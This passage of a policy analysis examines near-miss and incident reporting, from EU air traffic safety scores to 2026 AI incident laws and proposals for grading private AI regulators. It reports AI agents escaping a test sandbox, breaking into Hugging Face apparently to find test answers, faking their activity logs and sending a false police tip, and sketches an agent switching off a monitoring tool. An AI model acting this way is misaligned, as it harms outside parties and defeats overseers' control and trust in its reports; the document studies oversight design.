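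The Performance Review Body's *Advice on the Union-wide target ranges for RP4* (2023) gives a different reason for keeping the safety indicator general. It argues that the questionnaire is not designed to deal with individual safety problems, and that the performance scheme is not meant to manage safety. EASA handles particular risks through a separate process.

CANSO, the trade association for air traffic service providers, runs programmes in which members share safety data and compare their performance. Its rules forbid anyone to use another member's data for oversight, regulatory compliance or punishment, and require CANSO to conceal which provider the data came from. These rules protect the industry's own interests, but they also show that providers expect to share less if a regulator can use the data against them. Regulation 376/2014 separately limits what authorities may do with the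 reports they receive.

### Results

Most providers met the targets, but some targets were too easy to be much use. In 2015, the first year of the second period, 30 of 31 providers had already reached the target for safety culture, and 11 had reached the targets for the other four objectives. By the end of 2019 all 31 had met the safety culture target and 28 had met the other four. The exceptions were the providers in Cyprus, Latvia and Sweden. The Performance Review Body conceded that some of the targets, including the one for safety culture, had not been challenging enough.

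EASA made the questionnaire harder for the third period, so a provider whose practices hadn't changed would typically drop one level. The targets for three of the five objectives were also one level lower. When the pandemic disrupted air traffic, the EU revised the scheme's other targets but did not change the safety targets. By 2022, 16 of 36 providers had met all the safety targets, ahead of their plans, and another 11 needed to improve on only one or two questions. The Performance Review Body expected all 36 to meet the targets by the end of 2024, though it thought two or three were at risk of missing them.

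A harder questionnaire makes the providers' grades differ again, at least for a few years. But it also makes the grades a poor record of progress, because a provider that stays at level C from one period to the next may have improved a great deal. The Performance Review Body advises caution in comparing results across periods.

### How far to trust the answers

High scores could mean that providers had improved, that the questions were easy or that the answers were too generous. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations, but there are signs that generosity was a concern. The Performance Review Body has recommended that the verified levels reflect what EASA and national inspectors find, which suggests that they have not always done so. EASA's working group also proposed aligning the questionnaire's scoring with a tool that EASA uses in its oversight, so that EASA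 could compare the two.

National authorities may also apply different standards, as the FAA's field inspectors did. When the EU consulted on the scheme, providers and others asked for more coordination between authorities so that results would be comparable.

Some providers have lowered their own scores. Luxembourg's provider reported worse levels on several questions in 2022 than in 2021, although it was trying to reach the targets by 2023. This one case does not show that providers generally answer honestly.

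Another weakness of the questions is that EASA bases them on CANSO's *Standard of Excellence*, so the providers' own association largely wrote the standard regulators use to grade providers. This has advantages, because the association knows how air traffic control works and providers are likely to accept its advice. EASA's inspectors reviewed the latest version, but they were asked to look for requirements that might be too demanding rather than too lenient.

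Sweden's transport agency raised a more basic objection in 2011, telling EASA that a survey alone was a poor way to study culture and that inspectors also needed to talk to people in the organisation. A manager can truthfully document a just culture policy that controllers do not believe in. Controllers at Schiphol, for instance, did not report some events, though the rules required them to report everything.

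### The 2025 to 2029 period

The European Commission adopted targets for the fourth period in June 2024, according to its *SES performance and charging scheme*. *Commission Implementing Decision RP4 performance targets*, a summary by the regional airline association ERA, lists the levels providers must reach by the end of 2029: level D in safety risk management and level C in the other four objectives. These levels are the same as before, but the Performance Review Body expected most providers to begin the period one level lower because the questionnaire was becoming harder again. Planned additions to the questionnaire included controllers' fatigue, cyber-security and human performance.

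EASA's working group also wanted the questionnaire to cover how the targets for delays, cost and the environment affect safety, without setting a separate target for that effect. ETF (2025), a federation of transport workers' unions, accuses the Commission of putting cost-efficiency ahead of safety, capacity and the environment. The unions have an interest in protecting jobs, but the Performance Review Body also warned that the drive to improve capacity and environmental performance may put pressure on safety margins.

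The period began before all the plans were settled. In March 2026 the review body, by then called the Performance Review Board, published its *PRB Opinion n° 1-2026* (2026) on revised drafts of the countries' plans.

### Good management and safe skies

Grading providers on how they manage safety gives them little reason to suppress reports, because a provider cannot raise its level by recording fewer near misses, and a report that led to a useful change may help support a better answer. This is an argument from incentives, and the scheme's results do not show whether controllers reported more.

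However, the grade does not measure how safe the flying is. Two providers could both reach level D in risk management even if aircraft came too close together twice as often in one's airspace as in the other's. The Performance Review Body's 2023 advice compares providers' levels with their targets, but does not test whether providers with higher levels have fewer infringements or runway incursions. Such a test would be difficult because better-managed providers may also detect and report more of them.

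Questions about management can still expose dangers that a count would miss. Before the collision at Reagan National, a regulator who asked the FAA for its annual helicopter route reviews could have discovered that the records were missing, without knowing how many near misses there had been. But even if the FAA had produced complete records, the regulator would still have needed the radar data to find out how close the helicopters were coming to the jets.

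## Reporting of AI incidents and near misses in 2026

California and the European Union require AI developers to report serious incidents to a public authority, and New York will too from January 2027. Reporting near misses is still mostly voluntary. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, had broken into another company's computers during a test. California officials later said that state law had not required OpenAI to report this. The US government began demanding reports in October, but by early December it had not clearly promised developers any protection in return.

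### What developers must report

California's law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A developer must tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that faster reporting rules apply if people are in imminent danger. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

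1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
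4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

SB 53 protects developers from publicity more than from punishment. It exempts their reports from California's public records law, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, but the state may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other agencies. The law has no equivalent of the FAA's waiver or the FAA's ban on using reports in enforcement.

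Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report that combines and anonymises developers' reports. Under the text the California Legislature passed, Cal OES can also recognise a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, even if that rule does not require developers to report to California. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the office's portal also takes confidential reports from the public, so an employee or a victim can report something the developer has not.

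Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report incidents instead of SB 53's 15 days, and they will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads to any of the following:

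- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the act, and the code adds reporting deadlines. Signatories have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. The authorities must keep the information confidential, but the act does not give developers immunity for reporting.

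The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. In September the broadcaster CNA explained that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. Neither rule would normally cover a near miss.

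### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking other systems. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

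On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither statement explains which part of the definition excluded the breach.

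Most of the definition clearly does not fit. Nobody died or was injured, so the first and third categories do not apply, even though OpenAI had lost control of its agents. There was also no sign of damage near $1 billion.

It is less clear whether the fourth category applies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer. According to KQED, SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. Officials could still have judged that the agents' deception did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

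Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. At the August hearing, the chair of the assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Because the reporting threshold is so high, Cal OES could not tell from a lack of reports whether developers were obeying the law.

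California requires developers to report severe harm but, unlike most of the nine industries that Wei and Heim studied, has no separate voluntary channel for near misses. SB 53 therefore gives developers no designated place to report an event like the one in July.

### What followed the disclosures

Reactions to OpenAI's announcement were mixed. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive thanks OpenAI for its collaboration and some observers praise OpenAI's frankness, but David Krueger, who founded an advocacy group, says, "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it."

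More disclosures came over the next few weeks. Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during security tests, and Meta also disclosed unauthorised access. Outside researchers identified further events that they linked to OpenAI's agents.

By mid-September California's attorney general had announced an investigation into the OpenAI breach, and members of Congress had demanded records from the company, with little success. OpenAI had let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but limited them to 18 days of activity in June and July, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

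In Australia, an OpenAI agent gained access to data from a government agency and three other systems in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays an article in The Guardian. The government ordered an urgent review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. These include considering mandatory incident reporting and a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable measures to prevent harm. The prime minister called the privacy consequences minor.

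In early October Anthropic told Philadelphia's police that one of its models had sent them a false tip in July. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the police criticised the delay. Anthropic had discovered the tip only in late September, so most of the delay came from slow detection.

Developers kept disclosing events after the inquiries began, but this is only weak evidence that inquiries don't discourage reporting. A developer may disclose an event because it expects that the victim or an outside researcher will otherwise do so first. Hugging Face, for example, went public before OpenAI did. Nobody outside the companies knows how many events they have not disclosed.

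### The White House demands reports

On 4 October President Trump created an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that, during tests in May and August, one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website. None were processed. Anthropic published a report on several such events on 9 October.

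The same day, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reported a task force statement requiring all AI companies to disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalty or means of enforcement. There was no general federal duty to disclose in September, so it is unclear how a court would treat a company that refused.

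The task force first met on 15 October and assigned Emil Michael, the Defense Department's head of technology, to develop a process for AI companies to notify the government. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, his remit includes "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can penalise companies for deceiving consumers, took charge of a committee on law enforcement. Clayton said the government would enforce the law through the commission or the Justice Department.

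The task force publicly warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Clayton tells developers that they are responsible if their products hack a website, and also asks them for a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue.

It is hard to use near-miss reports both to learn and to judge performance. The FAA's 1975 programme asked people to report to the body that could penalise them, and it drew few reports. AI developers may have less choice about reporting than pilots did, because the White House can directly pressure a handful of companies. But it can press them only about events it already suspects or knows about.

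On 12 November, Michael reported progress on national standards for reporting by developers, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Task force members also discussed how critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, could report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. This would protect the victims of attacks more than the developers of the systems that carried them out. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on a software vendor's website, claims that the task force urged agencies to limit the liability of AI companies that report incidents, but CNA's account does not confirm this.

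Six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of these announcements included a finished process for reporting incidents.

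### Control incidents and control near-misses

On 16 October three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents that occur while a developer is training or testing AI agents. They were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance defines two kinds of event:

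- **Control incident.** One or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and these compromise the policies, controls or security measures that limit the task or keep humans in charge.
- **Control near-miss.** An event did not become a control incident, but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a program run faster on a test server. The agent finds that a monitoring tool is slowing the program down and switches the tool off. This is a control incident if the action counts as significant, even though nobody outside the company is affected. If a permission setting blocks the attempt, the event is probably a near-miss. If the agent switched the tool off because an attacker had hidden an instruction in a file it read, under the guidance the action counts as instructed, so it is not primarily a control incident.

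This covers far more than SB 53, which would include the first two events only if they also showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But developers still have to judge what is "significant" and what was "reasonably foreseeable", so two developers with identical events could honestly report different numbers.

Under the guidance, developers first meet any legal duty to report, for example to CISA or the police. They can then voluntarily share information about control incidents and near-misses with NIST's AI centre and a security centre at the NSA. This information should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised. Developers should also tell anyone whose systems the agent compromised, and keep tamper-proof logs.

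NIST sets technical standards and does not punish companies, so it could be a good custodian for the same reason as NASA. But a regulation also limits how the FAA can use NASA's reports. National Law Review's account of the guidance mentions no similar limit on how agencies may use a developer's report, and no waiver or de-identification. It also notes that the guidance does not address legal privilege, which can keep some documents out of court, and suggests that companies conduct investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate.

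That advice may be sensible for the company, but it could make reports less useful. Hoefer points out that a candid report shows what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Those details would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as another developer. National Law Review also predicts that the voluntary practices will become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. A developer that reports a near-miss may therefore supply evidence that it fell short of those practices.

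NIST's slides from a workshop in May, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing, which is meant for collective learning, from incident reporting, which means formally notifying an authority. The agency plans to examine what AI requires of each, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

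### Two proposals and the NASA model

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on 4 August. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's reporting system as a model. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published on 18 September, the research institute GovAI asked governments to extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to test a safe harbour, a rule that would shield developers from specified consequences if they report.

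| | NASA's system | SAFE draft | GovAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone in aviation, voluntarily | Organisations that choose to join, which then agree to report | Developers, by law |
| Custodian | NASA, which cannot penalise pilots | An industry exchange, with governments as observers | Public authorities, with independent investigations of serious events |
| Waiver of sanction | Yes, from the FAA, for inadvertent violations | None | A pilot safe harbour |
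| De-identification | NASA removes names, including airlines' | Confidential first report, but a later public one where appropriate | Not among its seven recommendations |
| Publication | Public database and newsletter | Factual report within 30 days "when appropriate"; shared guidance | Lessons shared across the industry |

SAFE's members would report when an AI system gets into another organisation's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it isn't authorised to. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, they would also report certain near misses. A member would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days and an account of its repairs within 90 days. It would still have to report an incident if its agent had mistaken a real system for a simulation.

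These rules are less like NASA's system than SAFE's supporters suggest. An Nvidia executive compared the software that records an agent's actions to a flight recorder, which investigators can use after an accident. NASA instead works mostly from people's own unverified accounts of less serious events. SAFE would be closer to a private accident investigator, with deadlines, preserved evidence and required repairs.

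SAFE would also differ from NASA's reporting system in who holds the reports. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, an essay by a pilot who once reported his own mistake to NASA, argues that the system works because NASA is public, does not regulate and has no commercial interest. SAFE's draft recommends that no single vendor or part of the industry should control its findings, but the industry as a whole would still have the main say. The essay argues that reports should stay confidential, that lessons should be public by default, and that the company whose system failed should not decide whether publication is safe.

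SAFE also cannot waive penalties, because it has no power to impose them. Another Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" from companies, which are used to sharing information about cyberattacks. That experience may not carry over, because a company that reports a criminal attack is usually the victim, while a developer that reports to SAFE may be describing harm its own agent caused to someone else.

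GovAI proposes combining compulsory reporting with legal protection, which is closer to Denmark's 2001 law than to NASA's system. It also wants developers to plan repairs and regulators to check that developers make them. The controllers at Reagan National lacked this kind of follow-up.

The effect of GovAI's safe harbour would depend on what it protects developers from. If it only ruled out fines for reported near misses, victims could still sue and regulators could still count the reports against the developer. Removing all liability would be hard to defend when an agent has harmed another company. A reader of the CircleID essay doubted that lawmakers or voters would accept even limited immunity for AI companies after the summer's disclosures.

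### When the reporter is a company

In aviation, the person who made the mistake usually decides whether to report it. A pilot can write to NASA without asking her airline. An AI agent's mistakes are visible mostly to its developer, and the developer's executives and lawyers decide what to disclose. They have to think about lawsuits, customers and competitors, so a promise not to discipline individual engineers would do little to make them disclose more.

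There are also very few of these companies. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an opinion article by the co-founder of a security firm, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. NASA, by contrast, receives thousands of reports a month from people across American aviation. If an authority deleted the developer's name from one of the 30 accounts, a reader would have only four companies to consider, and the type of test or the victim might reveal which one it was. ICAO's manual warns of the same problem when only one airline in a country flies a certain aircraft. California's annual report will be hard to anonymise for this reason.

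De-identification may work better in SAFE, because its members would include companies that merely use AI agents. But to be useful enough to act on, a report may have to include the name of the model involved, which would often identify the developer.

For some AI systems, no company is likely to report incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue for independent reporting that also covers open models, which anyone can download and run. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power malicious software that adapts as it spreads. If an agent that someone has downloaded does damage, the original developer may never hear about it.

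Incidents and near misses are also harder to count in AI than in aviation. When two aircraft come too close, that is one near miss. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a shared message board, and around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. A developer could reasonably count that as one incident or 700. Anthropic's 20 applications could be one incident, two or 20. Two developers' totals are comparable only if both follow the same counting rule.

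The most useful difference from other industries is that AI agents leave detailed logs. Most near misses elsewhere leave no record unless someone reports them, but an AI developer can search months of logs for events nobody noticed at the time. This can be slow. According to TechRadar, Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false tip to the police, and Google took about four months to confirm that one of its models had caused a breach in May.

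Searching old logs can also make a count misleading. After July, developers found and disclosed events from as far back as the spring, so the number of disclosures rose partly because they were looking harder. The agents may also have become more capable of causing trouble, and the disclosures alone are not enough to separate the two explanations. The FAA had the same difficulty when controllers' recorded errors jumped in 2010.

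Logs would be better evidence if someone outside the company could search them with a fixed rule and compare the results with the company's reports. That would give an estimate of the share of events that get reported, which nobody can calculate for NASA's system. One obstacle is that OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs, so an auditor would need records that agents cannot change, or the logs of the systems the agents reached. Another is that the developer owns most of the evidence, so outsiders' access depends on what the developer allows or what a regulator can make it hand over.

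## Grading private AI regulators on precursor counts

Some governments want private organisations to oversee AI developers under a public licence. A licensing authority would then have to judge how well each private AI regulator was performing. It could count the precursors at the developers each regulator oversees and give the best grade to the regulator with the fewest. Grading regulators this way is only a proposal, and California's 2026 law on private verification of AI sets no target for precursor counts, though a bill in Congress could encourage officials to use one.

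### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, while the industry bodies that write technical standards do not answer to voters. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works for Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. They propose dividing the work:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve them.
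2. Each developer must hire a licensed regulator, but can choose between several and switch later.
3. The regulator works out how to achieve the outcomes. It can set requirements, monitor the developer and, if the government authorises it, collect fines.

Regulators would compete for clients on cost and efficiency, which should encourage them to invest in better oversight tools. A regulator that fails to achieve the outcomes set by the government risks losing its licence, which is meant to stop regulators from competing by being lenient.

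An outcome can be a number or a principle. For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate or ask regulators to maintain public confidence in road safety. For the risk that an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon, Hadfield and Clark would start with a principle. A group of experts would judge whether a regulator's testing justified high confidence that the model was safe from this misuse and might add numerical measures later.

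In their examples, the government mostly checks the outcomes itself, by tracking car accidents, auditing random samples of bank transactions for money laundering, or trying to break into drones' software. A precursor count could serve as one of their numerical outcomes. But if the count came from voluntary reports, regulators and their clients could change it far more easily than the results of a random audit.

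### What California requires

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law creates independent verification organisations, auditors that the state designates as experts in assessing the risks of AI systems. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney), and the state's Government Operations Agency has until the start of 2028 to write the criteria and procedures.

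The enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates something much weaker than a regulatory market. No developer has to hire a verification organisation, and the organisations have no power to fine anyone. Each must send the agency and the legislature an annual report containing:

- summaries of its standards and methods
- changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence
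- changes to the information in its application

Under its procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, the agency must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. It must also consider conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence. A series of accidents at an organisation's clients might prompt the agency to examine the organisation's competence, but the law doesn't require the organisation to achieve any particular accident rate, precursor count or other outcome.

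An earlier draft came closer to setting one. The June version would have had verification organisations assess whether AI systems achieved "demonstrable outcomes" for safety and reliability, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), but the legislature dropped that wording. It had already dropped a provision under which courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case.

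Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this kind of verification, sponsored the bill. AI safety groups supported the June version and technology trade associations opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a proposed seven-member commission could not have enough expertise to set standards for every industry, which is a separate issue from counting near misses.

### The FRONTIER Act

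Congress is considering a stronger system under the FRONTIER Act, which two members introduced in the House in July 2026. The bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations, as LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) support the bill in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*. They argue that the public knows about the summer's break-ins by AI agents only because the companies involved disclosed them, and that no independent institution would otherwise have found them or required disclosure. Freedman runs Fathom, and Hadfield helped develop the regulatory model, so both have an interest in its success. Their point about disclosure is still fair, but a verification organisation would help only if it had no reason of its own to keep such events quiet.

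The bill's treatment of incident reports could create such a reason. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, the federal under secretary who licenses verification organisations would also receive developers' reports of critical safety incidents. Fathom welcomes the government's power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". Although that phrase does not mention counts, an official who needs evidence of how well a verifier's work holds up, and already has a file of incidents at its clients, may be inclined to count them.

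### The case for counting

Catastrophic accidents are too rare to use for grading. Suppose one private regulator's clients would cause a major accident every 20 years on average, and another's every ten. If accidents happen at random, the first regulator has a 78% chance of a clean record over five years and the second a 61% chance. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of which is better. But if the first regulator's clients had 200 near misses a year and the second's had 400, a complete count would probably reveal the difference within a few months. The count would be a good guide to safety if near misses and accidents had similar causes.

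Scores for management quality, like those the EU uses for air traffic services, are a common alternative to counting, but they do not show how often things go wrong. A private regulator could have excellent written procedures while its clients' AI agents kept escaping from their test environments.

*Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act without authorisation, argues that an adequate reporting system needs to count the cases that safeguards contained as well as the failures. If a developer's safeguards stop 95 of 100 attempted escapes, but outsiders hear only about the other five, the safeguards may look useless. A private regulator could use both figures to find out which safeguards work.

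Using counts to compare regulators is harder. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) examines the crash reports that makers and operators of automated vehicles must send to the US road safety agency. Some companies know more about their crashes than others, and several reports may describe the same crash. A company whose vehicles drive more miles also has more opportunities to crash. Similarly, a private AI regulator whose clients run ten times as many agents will probably see more near misses. The licensing authority could divide the count by the hours that agents worked, but this would not correct for clients that withheld near-miss reports.

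### From an engineer to the licensing authority

Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to tidy old code. The agent finds a customer's password in a file and tries it on the customer's server, but the password has expired. An engineer notices the failed login in the agent's logs. Four parties now have to report the incident or act on it, and each has a reason not to.

The engineer may have left the password in the file herself. Reporting the login could also delay her team's next release. The developer can promise not to discipline her, but the delay would still make her unpopular.

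The developer has to consider that the customer might sue or leave, and that its private regulator might demand expensive changes. The failed login harmed nobody, so California's rules probably don't require the developer to report it.

A private regulator that counts an event as a precursor gets a worse grade and risks annoying a client that chose it, pays it and can replace it. LawAI objects to this arrangement because a verifier's financial interests may conflict with high safety standards. SB 813 allows verification organisations to charge the developers they assess, but forbids any payment that depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable assessment, but a verifier may still worry about losing next year's contract.

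The licensing authority approved the regulator, so a rising precursor count may embarrass it in front of the legislature. If only two or three regulators exist, it may also be reluctant to revoke one's licence because that regulator's clients would have few alternatives.

Hadfield and Clark recognise several of these problems. They warn that private regulators may help clients cheat, and that competition may fail if only a few companies develop a given type of AI. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the FAA's supervision of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes as examples of what happens when governments neglect oversight. They also hope that rival regulators will expose each other's cheating. That could work if a rival took over a client and found old incidents in its logs, but the rival would usually have no access to those logs before then.

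LawAI would replace the arrangement with compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money if they are too lenient with a developer. But a developer would still have a reason to hide near misses if it expected each one to raise its premiums.

Losses compound along this chain. If engineers pass on 90% of the near misses they notice, developers pass on 80% of those, and private regulators pass on 80% of what they receive, about 58% reach the licensing authority. If those rates fall to 80%, 60% and 60%, only 29% do. The count halves without anyone ordering a cover-up, as could happen among Network Rail's contractors.

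### How silence earns the better grade

Suppose three private regulators start with identical records. Each regulator's clients detect 400 near misses a year and report 60% of them, so the licensing authority receives 240 reports per regulator. The authority then announces that fewer reports will earn a better grade.

Regulator A makes its clients improve their safeguards. Regulator B stops asking its clients about near misses, and they report fewer. Regulator C makes its clients install better monitoring, so they notice more of the near misses they were already having.

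| | Detected near misses | Reporting share | Reports | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at the start | 400 | 60% | 240 | |
| A, a year later | 300 | 60% | 180 | Second |
| B, a year later | 400 | 30% | 120 | First |
| C, a year later | 600 | 60% | 360 | Last |

Regulator B ranks first, although its clients are no safer and it now learns of fewer of their problems. Regulator C ranks last because it found problems that the others are still missing.

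Reversing the scale so that higher counts earn better grades would penalise A for improving, though it would also put C first and B last, which seems fairer. It would encourage padded counts too, as rewards for reporting could in English hospitals.

Regulators could also change their grades by choosing their clients. Suppose one developer files 200 of C's 360 reports. If C drops that developer, C's count falls to 160 and it overtakes A in the ranking. The developer may be unusually dangerous or unusually honest, but in either case other regulators have a reason to refuse it. Because the market has so few developers, one client moving between regulators could change the ranking more than a year of good oversight would.

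### When a developer gains by reporting

A developer that has noticed a near miss will report it, if it cares only about the consequences for itself, when:

L + W + qF > P + s

- **L** is the value of what it learns by reporting, such as advice on how to fix the problem.
- **W** is the value of a waiver of sanction.
- **q** is the chance that someone discovers the event if the developer conceals it.
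- **F** is the penalty for concealment.
- **P** is the penalty or other cost that reporting brings despite the waiver, such as a lawsuit.
- **s** is the cost of a worse score.

The licensing authority scores the private regulator, but a high count can also hurt the developer if the regulator then charges it more or threatens to drop it. This gives the developer a reason not to report near misses to the regulator, which has a similar reason not to pass reports on to the authority.

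For illustration, let L = 1, W = 2, P = 1, s = 4 and F = 20. The developer reports if 3 + 20q is greater than 5, so q must be above 10%. If the chance of discovery is lower, silence pays. Changing one number at a time shows how much each matters:

| Change | Chance of discovery needed for reporting |
|---|---|
| None | Above 10% |
| No score (s = 0) | None needed |
| The score matters twice as much (s = 8) | Above 30% |
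| No waiver (W = 0) | Above 20% |
| Heavier penalty for concealment (F = 100) | Above 2% |

With no score, the developer would report even if nobody else could ever find out, but with a score, whether it reports depends on the chance of getting caught. These values are invented, and real ones would vary from one event to another. The waiver would also be worth less when discovery was unlikely, so the formula probably overstates the case for reporting when q is very low.

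*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting systems may work better when they offer safe harbours or other incentives, or when they cover risks that reporters have a shared interest in reducing. In the formula, a safe harbour raises W and a shared interest raises L.

An authority can easily raise the fine F to encourage reporting, but to impose it, the authority would have to prove that the developer knew about the event. A developer could therefore avoid the fine by looking less carefully for events. Developers already have some room to do this. *Deviant Machines* reports that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of the samples in the training or testing runs behind two of the company's reported cases. OpenAI may have had good reasons for this, such as cost. An authority could respond by requiring a minimum level of monitoring and by extending the waiver to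 anything a developer finds when it searches its own records.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) uses a formal model to show why a legal duty to report may achieve little. In the model, the duty adds μρ to a company's incentive to reduce risk, where ρ is the probability that a reportable incident reaches the regulator in a usable form and μ measures the enforcement that may follow. μρ is small if the duty is narrow, companies under-report, or officials do not follow up.

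The formula treats ρ as fixed, but harsher enforcement could make companies report less. If μ doubled and ρ fell from 60% to 20%, the incentive to reduce risk would shrink by a third.

A high-stakes score can also draw a private regulator's staff away from other work. They might spend a week arguing that the failed login was not a near miss instead of examining the developer's plans for its next model. The count would reflect the outcome of the argument, but nobody would measure the work they had neglected.

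### Paying regulators for what they catch

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a regulatory market as a game. A private regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection. Developers see its choice and then decide whether to take safety seriously. The government can offer the regulator a "bounty", paid only for catching unsafe developers, or a "vigilant incentive", paid unless the government discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour.

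In their main example, good detection costs the regulator 1 and catches 60% of unsafe developers, while poor detection costs nothing and catches none. The government's payment is 1.2. Suppose developers behave safely only if their regulator has good detection:

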